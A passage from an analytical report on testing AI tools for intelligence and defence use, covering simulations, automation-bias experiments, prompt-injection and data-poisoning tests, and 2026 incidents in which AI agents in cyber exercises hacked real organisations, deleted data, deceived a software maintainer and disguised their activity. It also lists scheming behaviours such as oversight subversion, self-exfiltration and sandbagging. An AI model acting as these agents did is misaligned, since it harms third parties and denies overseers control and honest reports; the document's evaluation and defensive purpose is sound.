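Some of this difference comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per decision. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it. Most of the rest of the difference probably comes from the rules. In Touchent's game, launching guaranteed victory, the enemy could not retaliate, and the instructions did not mention civilians. A model that launches under those conditions may be treating the task as a puzzle. The same model refused nearly all of the veterans' questions.

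A simulation can therefore show that a model's advice is unstable, or that a certain kind of pressure makes it more aggressive, but not how often the model would give dangerous advice in a real crisis. A real adviser can ask for more information, consult allies or suggest a private message to the other side, and most of the simulations leave out these options. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, models chose it in 19% of crisis answers and 39% of the others. On arms control, every model that chose it proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

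Simulations also provide little evidence of how an official would respond to the advice. A minister might reject a reckless recommendation at once, but a slightly more aggressive list of options could influence the decision without anyone noticing. Comparing models with people would help as well. Lamparth and colleagues did this in 2024 with a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

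An agency that wants help drafting options can still borrow the methods. It could test the tool on one of the agency's own past crises, with and without a deadline, in two languages, and with the options in a different order. If the recommendation keeps changing, the agency might let the tool list options but not rank them.

### Summarising, judging sources and forecasting

Analysts are more likely to ask a model for a summary than for advice on whether to launch a missile. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) tested how well Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on GPT-4 Turbo, could summarise documents. They judged that it summarised a handbook and a mission report well and kept the main points when they asked for other lengths and formats. When they repeated a conversation on another day, however, its suggestions changed for no obvious reason.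 They did not count omissions or errors, so the trial shows only that the idea was promising. The Home Office's official pilot with asylum interviews is more informative because specialists checked each summary and rejected 9%.

The most relevant evidence on how well models judge sources comes from Li and colleagues, who removed or contradicted information in their combat scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.84 out of 1 for decision quality with the information intact, 0.74 with 40% of the sentences missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports from apparently credible sources replaced 40% of the facts. Models tended to pick one version and ignore the contradiction. In the coastline example, a model that did this would report the rumour of a naval visit without the harbour master's denial.

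The fall is worrying, but some of it may be unavoidable, because nobody can make the ideal decision when enough of the facts are missing. Without officers' scores on the same damaged scenarios, we can't tell how much of the fall is due to the model. A fairer test for analysts would reward a model for pointing out the conflict and explaining which source had better access to the facts.

Payne's games offer some evidence on forecasting, because the models predicted each other's moves. On a scale up to 1,000, Claude's predictions were off by an average of 85 points in games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The worst errors came near deadlines. In one game, Gemini warned that its opponent's repeated bluffs might hide a real attack, but it predicted only a threat, and the opponent attacked that turn. Intelligence analysts make the same mistake when they mention a warning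 sign but leave it out of their final estimate.

A forecaster is *well calibrated* if, for example, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Its average error does not show whether it is well calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. Forecasting 50% for every event scores 0.25, so a model with a higher score is less useful than that uninformed guess.

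An agency could take 200 questions from its archive whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended, then compare the model's score with that of the analysts' original forecasts. This would extend Payne's 2023 test on Ukraine beyond a single question. The agency would have to remove any later documents that reveal the outcomes.

### Are public benchmarks worth using?

These tests contain no secret documents and do not resemble real work, in which an analyst has an archive of earlier reports, colleagues to consult and days or weeks of background. The models also become outdated quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released flagship models newer than any in these studies, and several of the older tests used models from 2023 and 2024 that few agencies would now consider buying.

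All of this limits what a good score can prove, but a very bad score is still useful. An agency does not need secret data to rule out a model that writes a lawful plan only 31% of the time. Public tests also save the buyer work. Each scenario in WARBENCH took three to five hours to check and annotate, or roughly 400 to 700 hours in total, and later users do not have to repeat that. Johns and colleagues suggest that procurement officials require models to pass their benchmark before reaching secure networks. That is reasonable as long as a model that passes must still go through the agency's own tests.

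Before an agency rejects a product for failing some questions, it should repeat them on the version it would actually buy. FitzGerald and colleagues received some blank replies, which they attributed to filters around the model that a supplier could probably remove for a military customer.

Public questions can also leak into later models' training data. In 2025, Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their scenarios so that they could reuse them on new models. They released all the scenarios in their later nuclear benchmark so that others could check the work.

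## How should evaluators test for harm that nobody intended?

A tool can pass every benchmark and still cause harm because analysts stop checking its output, because its mistakes mostly affect speakers of one language, or because an agent does more than anyone asked. Evaluators can look for these problems by planting errors in a tool's output, comparing its error rates across groups, and giving agents tasks that they cannot complete within the rules. The tests themselves can be dangerous. In 2026, several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers during cyber security exercises.

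### An experiment with planted errors

A good test measures both over-trust in a tool and rejection of its correct advice. People who over-trust a tool may act on its wrong advice, or miss a problem because the tool did not mention it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) recounts a case of correct advice being rejected: in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that had correctly identified it as civilian.

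For the coastline tool, evaluators could ask 20 analysts to work through 20 bundles of reports each. Every analyst would have the tool's one-page summary for ten bundles, chosen at random, and only the original reports for the other ten. The evaluators would edit four of the ten summaries to contain a severe error, such as crediting the rumour about a naval ship to the port authority. The analysts would know that the tool makes mistakes, but not where. After each bundle they would decide whether to request satellite images. The evaluators would then measure:

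- *errors caught*, the share of planted errors that analysts correct or report before deciding
- *false alarms*, the share of sound statements that they reject
- *decision quality*, how often their decision matches that of experts who have read every report in full
- *time taken*, including any checking
- *confidence*, a rating from 0 to 100 for each decision, which evaluators compare with how often the analyst was right

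Suppose, using invented figures, that analysts without the tool take 40 minutes and decide correctly 90% of the time. With the tool they take 15 minutes, and decide correctly on 95% of the sound summaries but only 60% of those with a severe error. If a share e of the summaries produced in service have a severe error, the analysts' overall success rate is 95% − 35% × e. The tool therefore improves decisions only if fewer than one summary in seven has a severe error. If the analysts are just as confident on the faulty summaries as on the sound ones, they cannot tell which ones to check.

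The result will probably be too optimistic. According to a review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, people make more errors of this kind with a tool that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Analysts who find a mistake in every third summary will become suspicious, but in ordinary work they might go weeks without seeing one. Planting errors in only 2% of summaries would be more realistic, but only four of the 200 summaries in this experiment would then contain one. One compromise is to run the experiment first, then plant occasional errors during ordinary work and have a supervisor reveal each one before anyone acts on it.

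The experiment's effective sample is also smaller than 80, because some analysts check more carefully than others and the results are therefore not independent. If analysts catch 48 of the 80 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%. With a modest correlation of 0.2 within each analyst's results, the 80 results are equivalent to about 50 independent ones, and the 95% confidence interval is 46% to 74%.

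### What studies of over-trust have found

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment in a security setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

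Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. This over-trust levelled off among people with the strongest background in AI. The findings suggest that a brief introduction to AI could make staff less careful, although the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. It also provides little evidence about specialists, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered its questions about AI correctly.

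Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 of the original participants who were 25 or younger and had been to university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the earlier participants. Judging by the trial counts, the totals used to calculate these percentages seem to include trials where the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials where the advice was wrong, their adjusted estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the earlier participants.

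They also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates distrust, because it seems to count everyone who kept their first answer, including those who were already right. An agency running its own experiment should count a rejection only when the advice contradicted the analyst's first answer.

The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but so may other differences between them and the public. The cadets volunteered for the survey, took it three years after the public did, and did much better on the practice task (77% correct, against 52%). The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but it could not fully adjust for changes in public awareness of AI between 2022 and 2025.

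Neither experiment involved a language model, and recognising a wing shape in seven seconds is very different from checking a page of fluent prose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent research on office work in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a subject when they had learned the least. Both findings are worrying for summarising tools. It is unclear whether anyone has published a planted-error experiment with intelligence analysts and a language model, so agencies will probably have to run their own.

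### Do warnings and human review help?

Janjeva and colleagues recommended that the interfaces of national security tools carry explicit warnings about accuracy and reliability. A permanent banner saying that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to help much, because it is the same for sound and faulty summaries. More specific information may work better. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still in testing. This information made almost no difference to the young members of the public.

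A specific warning for the coastline tool might be that the tool credits claims to the wrong source in 3% of Russian reports. Evaluators can test the warning by showing it to a random half of the analysts. The warning works if those analysts catch more errors than the rest without raising more false alarms. If false alarms also increase, the warning has only made the analysts more suspicious in general.

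*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can also increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. This favours linking each sentence of a summary to its source passage over having the model justify the summary in a paragraph. The asylum tool that the Home Office piloted had no such links.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's recommendation, which also reduces over-reliance. This suits tools that recommend an action. With a summarising tool, it uses up most of the time saved, because analysts have to read the reports before they can form a view. The coastline team could do it for one bundle in ten, and for any bundle that might lead to a costly request.

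Many policies rely on a human reviewer as the final safeguard. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that over-trust weakens a person's ability to control a system. It draws on accidents with Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences, and recommends changes to training, design and working processes. Evaluators should therefore test the reviewers as well as the tool. JSP 936 lets teams count human checks as a precaution when rating a project's risk, and planting errors in the tool's output would show how well those checks work.

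### Errors that fall on some groups more than others

A tool that screens messages can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes on one language or community. Testers should report missed threats and false flags separately for each group, which takes more data than many teams expect. The cross-government testing framework uses the example of error rates of 5% and 9%. Testers need about 630 cases from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An agency with thousands of English messages and 60 Somali ones cannot tell whether the tool works equally well in both languages, and it should say so in its test report instead of giving an average.

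Checking many groups makes false alarms more likely. If testers make ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is about a 40% chance that at least one significant difference will appear by chance alone. They should repeat the test on fresh cases before concluding that the tool is biased.

Equal error rates can still have unequal effects. Suppose a tool catches 90% of threats and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages in two communities that each send 10,000 messages. One community's messages include 100 threats, and the other's include 10.

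| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | 90 | 9 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 99 | 100 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 48% | 8% |

If an officer treats every flag alike, most of the people they investigate in the second community will be innocent. The test can reveal this, but whether the purpose justifies it and whether a less intrusive method would do are legal judgements.

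Testers can also change one detail at a time. They might take a report about a man photographing a port and make copies that differ only in his name. If the tool describes him as a tourist in one summary and a suspect in another, it is adding a judgement that the report does not contain.

### Warrants and deletion

Janjeva and colleagues advised agencies to consider in detail how language models might affect their compliance with warrants. To test this, an agency could build an archive of 1,000 invented records and have lawyers mark the 600 that an imaginary warrant covers. Testers would then ask the system 300 questions, including some best answered from the other 400 records. They would need logs of every record the system opened, because a record can influence an answer without being quoted in it.

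Even a perfect result on 300 questions would support only a claim that the system breaches the warrant less than 1% of the time. If analysts ask 1,000 questions a week, that could still mean up to ten breaches a week. Using access controls to block the system from the other records, and then testing those controls, is safer than instructing the model to ignore those records.

Inference is harder to control. A system might combine several records that the warrant covers and conclude that a suspect's neighbour is seriously ill. Testers can count such conclusions, but a lawyer has to decide whether drawing them is an intrusion the warrant does not allow.

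A deletion test would compare two copies of a model. Engineers would train one copy on 200 invented records, then apply their removal method. They would not train the other copy on those records. If the first copy answers 30% of questions about the records correctly and the second only 5%, traces remain. Similar scores would be encouraging but would not prove that the data was gone, because a differently worded question might still elicit it. Lawyers would have to decide whether a trace that nobody has extracted counts as keeping the data. An agency that needs certainty should keep such material out of training.

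### Agents that broke into real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic's longer assessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth incident.

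In all four cases, the model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software in a public library; 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter a database | Time ran out while it was preparing another version |
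| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | It concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Made its own target unreachable, tried to abandon the task, then broke into another organisation's machine | It used up its computing allowance |

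In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had believed "arguably reasonably" that everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded instead that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards carrying on and that its behaviour was reckless. Researchers had shown separate copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described incoming evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

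Further experiments replayed the runs with small changes. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs that the environment was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged this from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to whether it had permission. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unaltered replays, in 23% when a notice on the system prohibited access, and in none when its operator prohibited it.

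The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when researchers had just reminded it to keep to the systems named in its task, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. An agency that states an agent's operating limits once, at the start of a long task, should test whether the agent still observes them many steps later.

Britain's evaluation body, AISI, had a similar incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise with seven models in July 2026, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to press the maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour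 of the first alert and found no evidence of real-world harm.

The 19 actions came from ten runs. Nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, a rate of about 21%. That rate is hard to generalise because the runs were not independent, as one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, and because some instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task by permitted means. These failures are also not universal. In August, METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, reported that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

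### Making the test safe

AISI had left internet access open on purpose, because agents needed to download tools and a human attacker would have it too. It acknowledged that it had not revisited this choice quickly enough as models improved. The lessons that AISI and Anthropic drew from their incidents apply to any agency that tests agents:

- Check every route to the internet beforehand, and open only those that the test needs.
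- Tell the agent which systems it may touch.
- Confirm that a permitted solution exists, unless the test is about impossible tasks.
- Monitor the run live, so that staff or software can stop it.
- Design the containment for an agent that tries to exceed its limits.

The Opus 4.6 incident suggests that evaluators should also make sure the agent can give up. Its command to abandon the task did not work, and it tried seven more times during the run.

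Fitness tests should be less risky than these exercises, which ran without the suppliers' usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic found that those safeguards would have blocked its three main incidents. But in simulations of ordinary software work, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its test environment in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1. An agency should therefore keep the test network separate from its operational systems and real intelligence records.

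### Will the agent stay within its limits?

Once the test is contained, evaluators can look for overreach by giving the agent a task it cannot properly finish. For the coastline agent, they might put an important report behind a login page on a copied website and leave a colleague's password in a shared folder. The agent should tell the analyst that it did not have access to the report. Evaluators should record separately whether the agent used the password, and whether it disclosed that the report was missing or wrote the summary as if it had everything it needed.

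Before its incidents, Anthropic had not run a cyber exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no solution within the rules. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the two newer models, did clearly better than Mythos 5 but no better than the older Opus 4.6, at 21%. Buyers should not assume that a later model will behave better. These rates probably overstate how often the models would act this way in normal use, because the test software was designed to provoke bad behaviour.

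OpenAI built a comparable test after the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A buyer would need to know the number of runs to interpret the result for GPT-6 Astra, since 50 runs without a failure are compatible with a true rate of up to 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

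### Deception, sabotage and deliberate underperformance

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, proposed that US defence and intelligence agencies test for a more deliberate kind of misbehaviour. They work at Apollo Research, which specialises in such tests and so has an interest in the recommendation. Their concern is *scheming*, in which a model pursues goals its developers or users did not intend while hiding its abilities or objectives. They want agencies to look for at least eight behaviours:

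| Behaviour | What the model tries to do |
|---|---|
| Oversight subversion | Disable the mechanism that monitors it |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy what it believes are its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, to another place |
| Sandbagging | Perform badly on purpose |
| Sabotage | Undermine a task or system |
| Covert whistleblowing | Report information to others without telling the user |
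| Reward hacking | Game the score instead of doing the task |
| Covert privilege escalation | Secretly gain access to a restricted tool |
| Intentional lying | Misrepresent facts, including its own actions and abilities |

Covert whistleblowing is an unusual risk for a government user. If a developer trains a model to protect privacy and refuse to help with serious harm, the model could come into conflict with an agency that uses it for surveillance. It might then send secret material to the press, or to company staff without security clearance. Pistillo and Stix present this as a hypothetical risk to agencies.

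Testing for unintended harm is like a background check, because no evaluation can guarantee that a model is reliable, but some can reveal reasons to doubt it. Agencies should write down in advance what results they expect. They should also run *control evaluations*, which test whether the safeguards around a model would contain it if it misbehaved. These are valuable because they do not depend on detecting the model's intentions.

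The main objection is that researchers have mostly seen scheming in contrived settings, often after giving a model a conflicting goal and information about its own situation. Pistillo and Stix accept that most of the evidence comes from controlled settings and that current models may not pose imminent dangers. A defence ministry with three months to choose a summarising tool could reasonably ask why it should spend two weeks of that on tests built on fictional blackmail scenarios.

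The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection but don't remove it. AISI's agents deceived real people although nobody had told them to, and one edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. But AISI's incidents and Anthropic's both happened in artificial exercises that told a model to attack something. The models were trying too hard to finish their work, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to conceal evidence.

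Agencies should therefore start with the behaviours closest to ordinary work, such as misreporting what the agent did, using restricted tools, and gaming a score. Evaluators can test for misreporting by comparing an agent's account of its work with its logs. Self-exfiltration matters less for a model that runs on a supplier's servers and has no access to its own weights. It matters more if the agency hosts the model and gives agents control over the machines it runs on.

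### When a model recognises the test

All these tests are harder to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested. The GPT-6 Astra card describes "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how testers will grade or reward it. OpenAI advises readers to interpret an absence of failures alongside its findings on whether the model recognises evaluations.

A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in service, which makes the result too reassuring. It might also behave worse, because it thinks its actions have no real consequences. In Anthropic's simulations, models took severely harmful actions only when their reasoning correctly treated some part of the situation as fake. Nobody can tell from those runs alone how the same models would act if they believed the people and systems were real.

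Evaluators can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from genuine old reports, with their usual spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and by avoiding tidy scenarios with an obvious temptation. They can also count how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test, and compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest. This catches only some cases, because models do not always write down everything that influences them. Evaluators can therefore also check test results against logs from real work. If an agent that never opened a restricted folder during testing opens one in its first month of service, the agency should stop relying on the test result.

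## How should a system be tested against deliberate interference?

Testers should attack the system by every route an opponent could use, and record how often they succeed and how much damage they do. An opponent could hide instructions in a document that the system reads, corrupt the model's training data, use the system to steal secrets, or tamper with it through the supplier. Tests are good at exposing weak defences but poor at finding behaviour that somebody has hidden. This is one of the main arguments for banning suppliers based in hostile states, however well their models do in tests.

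### Hidden instructions

The coastline tool reads newspapers, shipping websites and social media, so anyone who can publish there can put text in front of the model. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a system will read, hoping that the model will follow them as if they came from its user. This can work because the model receives the analyst's request and the report as one stream of text, and may treat part of the report as an instruction. A hostile navy could use this technique to keep the harbour master's denial out of the summary. If the tool is an agent, the attacker might instruct it to send files to an outsider.

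To test for this, the team could copy 200 ordinary reports and insert a harmless instruction into each copy, such as ending the summary with an unusual word. It would then measure how often the system follows the instruction, how often it warns the analyst, and whether the rest of the summary stays accurate. The team should also run the unaltered reports to check that the system doesn't reject them by mistake, because military news often quotes orders and a filter that rejected every report containing one would make the tool useless.

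If the system obeys none of the 200 instructions, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, an opponent who plants 100 documents has about a 78% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰), assuming the attempts are independent. The test also covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. The agency should therefore give its red team time to study the defences and adapt. It should also limit what a successful attack could do, for example by preventing a summariser from sending messages or opening other files, so that an attack could only make the summary worse.

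### Corrupted training data

Developers train language models on vast amounts of public text, which attackers can try to poison. One aim is to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. According to War on the Rocks, Anthropic and AISI showed that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in a mid-sized model with 13 billion parameters. One person could write that many documents. A model with a backdoor can still pass the leading safety benchmarks if the tests don't include the trigger.

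Testers can guess at triggers, for example by writing pairs of reports that differ only in the name of a ship, military unit or country that an opponent would care about, and counting how often the summaries differ in ways the change of name does not justify. If the agency adapts the model with its own data, it can also check where each document came from and compare the model's behaviour before and after.

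Passing a test on ordinary reports is weak evidence that no one has tampered with a tool. Suppose an opponent has made the tool fail whenever a report contains a certain phrase, and the phrase normally occurs in one report in a million. A test on 3,000 ordinary reports has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The test may correctly show that the tool fails on fewer than one ordinary report in 1,000, but that rate doesn't limit how often the tool fails in use, because the opponent chooses when the phrase appears.

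ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (European standard EN 304 223, 2025) states that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". It requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, and recommends recording the web address and date of each source. With these records, developers can check whether an attack discovered later affected their model.

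### Theft of data through the system

If a system can open files that its user is not allowed to see, the user may be able to trick it into revealing them. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an AI purchasing agent with broad access to an organisation's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, then uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions.

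To measure this risk, testers could plant 50 invented records, each with a unique made-up name, among files that ordinary users may not see. They would then log in as ordinary users and try to extract the names through questions and doctored documents, counting those that appear in answers or in the network's outgoing traffic. If engineers have trained the model on sensitive records, testers should also try to make it repeat them.

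A clean result covers only the routes that the testers tried and watched. A search for made-up names would also miss an answer that describes an informer's job without naming the person. Access controls are the stronger protection, as they are for records outside a warrant.

### A compromised supplier

An attacker who breaks into a supplier could alter a model before delivery or in an update, and a hostile government could order the supplier to do the same. If the agency runs the model on its own machines, it can start by checking the *cryptographic hash*, a short code, calculated from a file, that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI's standard requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share, and requires organisations to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

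A matching hash shows that the agency has the file the developer released, but not that the file was safe to begin with. An agency that uses a model on the supplier's servers has no file to check. Unless the supplier discloses changes, the agency can only repeat a fixed set of questions and look for differences. A change that affects one answer in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of showing up in a set of 500.

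Attackers can also compromise a system through its add-ons. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers publish malicious tools for agents under names that resemble real ones, and recommends restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions.

### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

In September 2025, the US evaluation body CAISI published a security assessment of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies.

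| Test | Main result |
|---|---|
| Software and cyber tasks | The best US model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model |
| Agent hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| Political content | DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |
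| Cost | One US model cost 35% less on average for similar performance |

The hijacking result matters most to an intelligence agency, because outsiders write much of what its tools read. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. However, NIST's announcement gives only the ratio between hijacking rates. A twelvefold difference could mean 6% against 0.5% or 60% against 5%, and a buyer would respond very differently to the two. The jailbreaking result matters less where the users are vetted staff, who often want a model that refuses fewer requests.

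Critics questioned the cost comparison. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, pointed out that the comparison used prices for online access, although anyone can install DeepSeek's models on their own machines. The comparison also left out newer versions, for which DeepSeek had cut prices by more than half. An agency with secret documents would probably run the model itself, so the price comparison would be of little use, but the hijacking result would still be relevant.

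The presentation was also political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The figures are more credible than this framing suggests, because CAISI ran the same tests on American models. But the main findings show that DeepSeek's models had weak defences, not that they had a backdoor, and weak defences could result from haste rather than sabotage.

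In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An agency that tested the model only in English could be badly misled about how it would handle reports written in Chinese.

CAISI's 2026 evaluations have focused on capability. In April, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it assessed Kimi K3 with Britain's AISI. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed.

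In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, the most cyber-capable *open-weight* model so far (one whose weights anyone can download). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got round the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These results are mostly about misuse, so an agency can use them to judge how much a model could help an attacker, but not how easily an attacker could turn it against its own user.

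### Rules on security testing

ETSI's standard sets out 13 principles and builds on a British government code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The standard requires organisations to test a system before deployment, and says they should use independent security testers with relevant skills. Developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. But the standard does not specify how many attacks to try or what share of them may succeed, so two organisations could both comply after very different amounts of testing.

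The US defence act for 2026 has two sections on AI security. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Department of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy. The policy must address prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and supply chain attacks, and include standards for testing and monitoring. The department also had to give Congress a review of its current practices by 31 August. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

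*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires the department to write a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, tampering and theft, and then enforce it through procurement rules. The framework also covers the software that evaluators use to judge whether a system is trustworthy, which should help keep tests secret. The department must weigh the benefits of the rules against any resulting slowdown in AI development. The section sets no deadline for the framework itself.

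The most cautious advice on agents is in *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, which six cyber security agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The text on the Australian Signals Directorate's website advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them unrestricted access. Testers should try attacks on an isolated copy of the system, and vary the agent's tools, its level of autonomy and the presence of other agents.

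The six agencies acknowledge that such tests have limits. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated. The agencies conclude that gaps in current methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". An agency could probably follow their advice when using the coastline agent, which reads public reports and leaves requests for satellite images to people. It could not do so with an agent that searches intercepted messages, because that material is sensitive. Agencies that want to use agents on sensitive material will need guidance that goes further.

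### Should agencies ban models by country of origin?

Section 1532 of the US act gave the Department of Defense 30 days to remove from its systems any AI developed by DeepSeek or High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm that backs DeepSeek. Contractors may not use that AI in their work for the department. The Congressional Research Service and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) describe a broader ban on systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* only requires the Secretary of Defense to consider issuing guidance on other companies from those countries. The secretary can waive the ban for testing and research, which would let evaluators study the models.

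The Republican chairs of two House committees want to go further and bar Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The recommendation follows a seven-month investigation, on which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report in November 2026.

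The chairs compare AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. AI models could be harder to remove because developers can adapt and rename them, then build them into other products. The chairs also found that the models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

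Some of their evidence has little to do with whether a model is safe for its user. They describe break-ins at South Korean banks by an attacker whose software ran on a DeepSeek model, but a ban on buying the model would not stop a criminal from downloading it. They also cite an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which accuses six Chinese developers of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The accusation may be a reason to distrust the companies, but it is not evidence of a backdoor.

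Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), a summary of reporting by Rest of World. This is only mildly reassuring, because backdoors are hard to find and an intelligence service that found one might keep it secret. The chairs' report has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot see all of their evidence.

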